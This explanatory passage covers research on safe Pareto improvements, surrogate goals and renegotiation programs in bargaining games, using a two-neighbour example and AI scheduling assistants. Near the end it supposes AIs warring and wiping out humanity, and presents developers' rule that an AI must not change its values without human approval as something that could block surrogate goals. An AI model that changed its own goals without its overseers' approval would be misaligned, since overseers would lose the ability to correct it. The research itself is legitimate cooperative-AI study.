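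In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for safe Pareto improvements that use only promises whose violation can be seen from how the game is played. One such promise is disarmament, where a player promises not to take certain actions. Ann could easily see whether Bo had broken a promise not to harm her, but it would be much harder for her to check whether he had kept a promise to demand only what he would have demanded otherwise.

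#### Surrogate goals

The idea of safe Pareto improvements grew out of an earlier idea, in which an agent gives its successor a new goal that it doesn't otherwise care about, so that others threaten that goal instead of the things it values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Oesterheld proposed this earlier idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a blog post in 2017.

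For example, Bo could appoint a representative who hates to see a particular garden gnome broken, and who gives in to threats against the gnome exactly as often as to threats of real harm. If smashing the gnome would lower Ann's payoff by 0.9 and harming Bo would lower it by 1, she would rather threaten the gnome. If the representative refuses and she carries out her threat, she gets 1.1 instead of 1, and Bo gets 2 instead of −2. Ann doesn't have to agree to anything, but she has to believe that the representative will take threats against the gnome seriously. CLR suggests that a target could make up for any doubt by giving in to such threats when carrying them out would lower the threatener's payoff even less.

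### Whether the neighbours would demand more

A milder breakdown can encourage bigger demands, much as insurance can encourage people to take more risks. In the race for a share of 7, Ann commits if she thinks the chance c that Bo is committing is below one third. If they expected to leave each other alone after a breakdown, each would get 2 from it. Ann would then expect 7 − 5c from committing, and would commit whenever c was below two thirds. Bo's limit would rise from one quarter to two thirds. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is committing, both wait when a breakdown means harm, and get 5 each. When a breakdown means being left alone, both commit and get 2 each.

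This doesn't contradict the definition, which compares outcomes with the original strategies held fixed. But Bo would be right to refuse the arrangement if joining it made Ann raise her demand. CLR describes two conditions that might reassure him.

Under *participation independence*, Ann demands the same amount as she would if Bo had not joined, so he cannot lose by joining. Under *foreknowledge independence*, which is stricter, she demands the same amount as she would if she had known beforehand that he wouldn't join. Suppose Ann asks everybody for 6 because she expects most people to accept a mild breakdown, but would have asked Bo for 5 if she had known he would refuse. Her demand doesn't depend on whether he joins, so she meets the first condition but not the second. If Bo stays out, he faces a higher demand than he would have if nobody had invented safe Pareto improvements.

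CLR considers it an open question which condition bargainers would insist on. If they insist on foreknowledge independence, the order of an agent's decisions may matter a great deal. A representative who already cares about the gnome has something to lose from a threat against the gnome, so it has no reason to inflate its demands. But if Bo chooses the demands first, knowing that only a gnome will suffer, he may ask for more.

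Ann and Bo could also choose a mild fallback that preserves Ann's bargaining advantage. If they only agreed to leave each other alone after a breakdown, each would get 2, and a bargainer who applied Nash's formula to that fallback would give Ann only 5. If Bo also paid Ann 1 after a breakdown, they would get 3 and 1. Ann's no-deal payoff would then exceed Bo's by 2, as it does under mutual harm, so the formula would still give Ann 6 and Bo 4. This removes one reason to change their demands, although they would still fear a breakdown less than before.

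### Programs that renegotiate

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask whether each side would have its own reason to use such an arrangement. In their program game, each player picks the best program given its beliefs about the other player's program. Those beliefs may be wrong, so the programs can conflict.

In their example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting for two players. The first slot is worth 3 to one player and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both players get 0. Each player thinks that if their own program always chooses their favourite slot, the other's program will probably agree to it. Both therefore submit programs that always choose their own favourite, and the meeting doesn't happen.

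A *renegotiation program* adds a second stage to whatever program a player would have chosen, which DiGiovanni and colleagues call the default. Ann's would work as follows:

1. Check whether Bo's program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, act as the default would.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do to each other.
3. Compare the improvements that the two programs propose on that outcome. If they propose the same one, carry it out.
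4. If they don't, do what the defaults would have done.

If the default demands are 6 and 5 and both programs propose leaving each other alone, the neighbours get 2 each. The assistants could similarly agree on the third slot whenever their first choices clash.

With the second stage added, Ann's program acts as the default would if Bo's program doesn't renegotiate or proposes something different. If the proposals match, she does at least as well as before. Adding the stage can hurt her only if Bo's program treats her worse for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume she is certain that, whenever the two programs don't end up renegotiating with each other, his responds to hers exactly as it would to her default. They also assume that a player who expects the same payoff either way will choose to renegotiate. Under these assumptions, each player is willing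 to use some renegotiation program, whatever else it believes about the other.

#### Agreeing on which improvement to use

If, after a clash, Ann proposes dividing the 10 into 6 and 4 and Bo proposes 5 and 5, they are in conflict again. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already identified this problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce it by having each program specify a set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a rule known to both players picks an outcome that is Pareto optimal within the overlap. Otherwise, the defaults take effect.

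Naming more outcomes can leave an agent worse off. If Ann adds a poor outcome to her set, the rule might pick it when Bo would have accepted something better for her. Her set therefore has to depend on Bo's program, so that she offers the poor outcome only when it would help.

Even with sets, DiGiovanni and colleagues can guarantee each player only the lowest payoff that player gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the scheduling game, this floor is 1 for each player, since even the other player's favourite slot is worth that much.

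The floor is what each player would get by giving in completely. Suppose Ann hopes that Bo will let her have the whole 10, leaving him with 0. If he would also get 0 after a clash, her willingness to renegotiate gives him no reason to hold out. If he would get 2, he would rather clash. So Ann can safely add outcomes that raise Bo's payoff to 0 but no higher, while leaving her with 0 or more. Bo can do the same for Ann. Both sets of added outcomes then include the one where each gets 0, so the programs can avoid mutual harm.

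For the neighbours, the floor is (0, 0), assuming a contract can give one of them all 10. That is better than −1 and −3, but worse than being left alone. If no contract could give either of them less than 2, the floor would rise to (2, 2). If contracts could also make them pay out of their own pockets, the floor would fall below zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the neighbours will agree to leave each other alone, though they may still do so, particularly if Ann never hoped for more than 6.

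The proof also assumes that when Ann adds these outcomes, she is certain Bo won't punish her by removing others she would have preferred. The rule for picking outcomes must also be consistent, so that adding outcomes at least as good for both players as the current choice never leads to a worse one. Both players have to use the same rule, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this is like settling on a programming language, because neither player has a reason to prefer one rule to another.

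Further rounds of renegotiation do not raise the floor, even if each round improves on the previous outcome. Suppose each player believes that if it concedes very little, the other will give up almost everything by the last round. Both then make tiny concessions and finish barely above the floor. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that such beliefs can satisfy all their assumptions.

### Where the guarantees stop

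CLR, where DiGiovanni works, has since listed several weak points in the 2024 result. One is that the program offers the floor to any partner that renegotiates using sets, so Bo loses little by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional on his behaviour seems to solve the problem, but CLR still needs to confirm that formally.

The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation may also be too strong. If Ann offers Bo the floor only when he doesn't bargain harder because of it, he has no reason to bargain harder. But this works only if he responds to the details of her program. He might avoid studying them, for fear that she could exploit what he learns, and demand more from anyone who renegotiates. Ann also needs to verify what Bo's program would have done in situations that never arise. CLR hopes that surrogate goals would make this easier, because she could check that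 he had changed his representative's goals and left all the bargaining to it.

The 2024 proof also assumes that the players choose their programs independently. In DiGiovanni's later model, an agent can announce a commitment early to influence the other's choice. CLR's unpublished work suggests that the main argument still holds, but CLR has not yet checked this precisely.

Oesterheld has raised the more basic question of why agents should start from their default strategies at all. Suppose Ann and Bo would by default demand 6 and 5 and harm each other. Leaving each other alone is clearly better, but Ann might do better still by demanding 5, and comparing outcomes with the default can't rule that out. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly avoid this problem by letting any program serve as the default.

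Agents could also lose the chance to use these methods before they need them. If Ann has bound herself to do harm whenever Bo refuses 6, with no exception for renegotiation, Bo's willingness to renegotiate achieves nothing. CLR gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had already wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. CLR thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement, but it doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. It has found that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even when given substantial background material.
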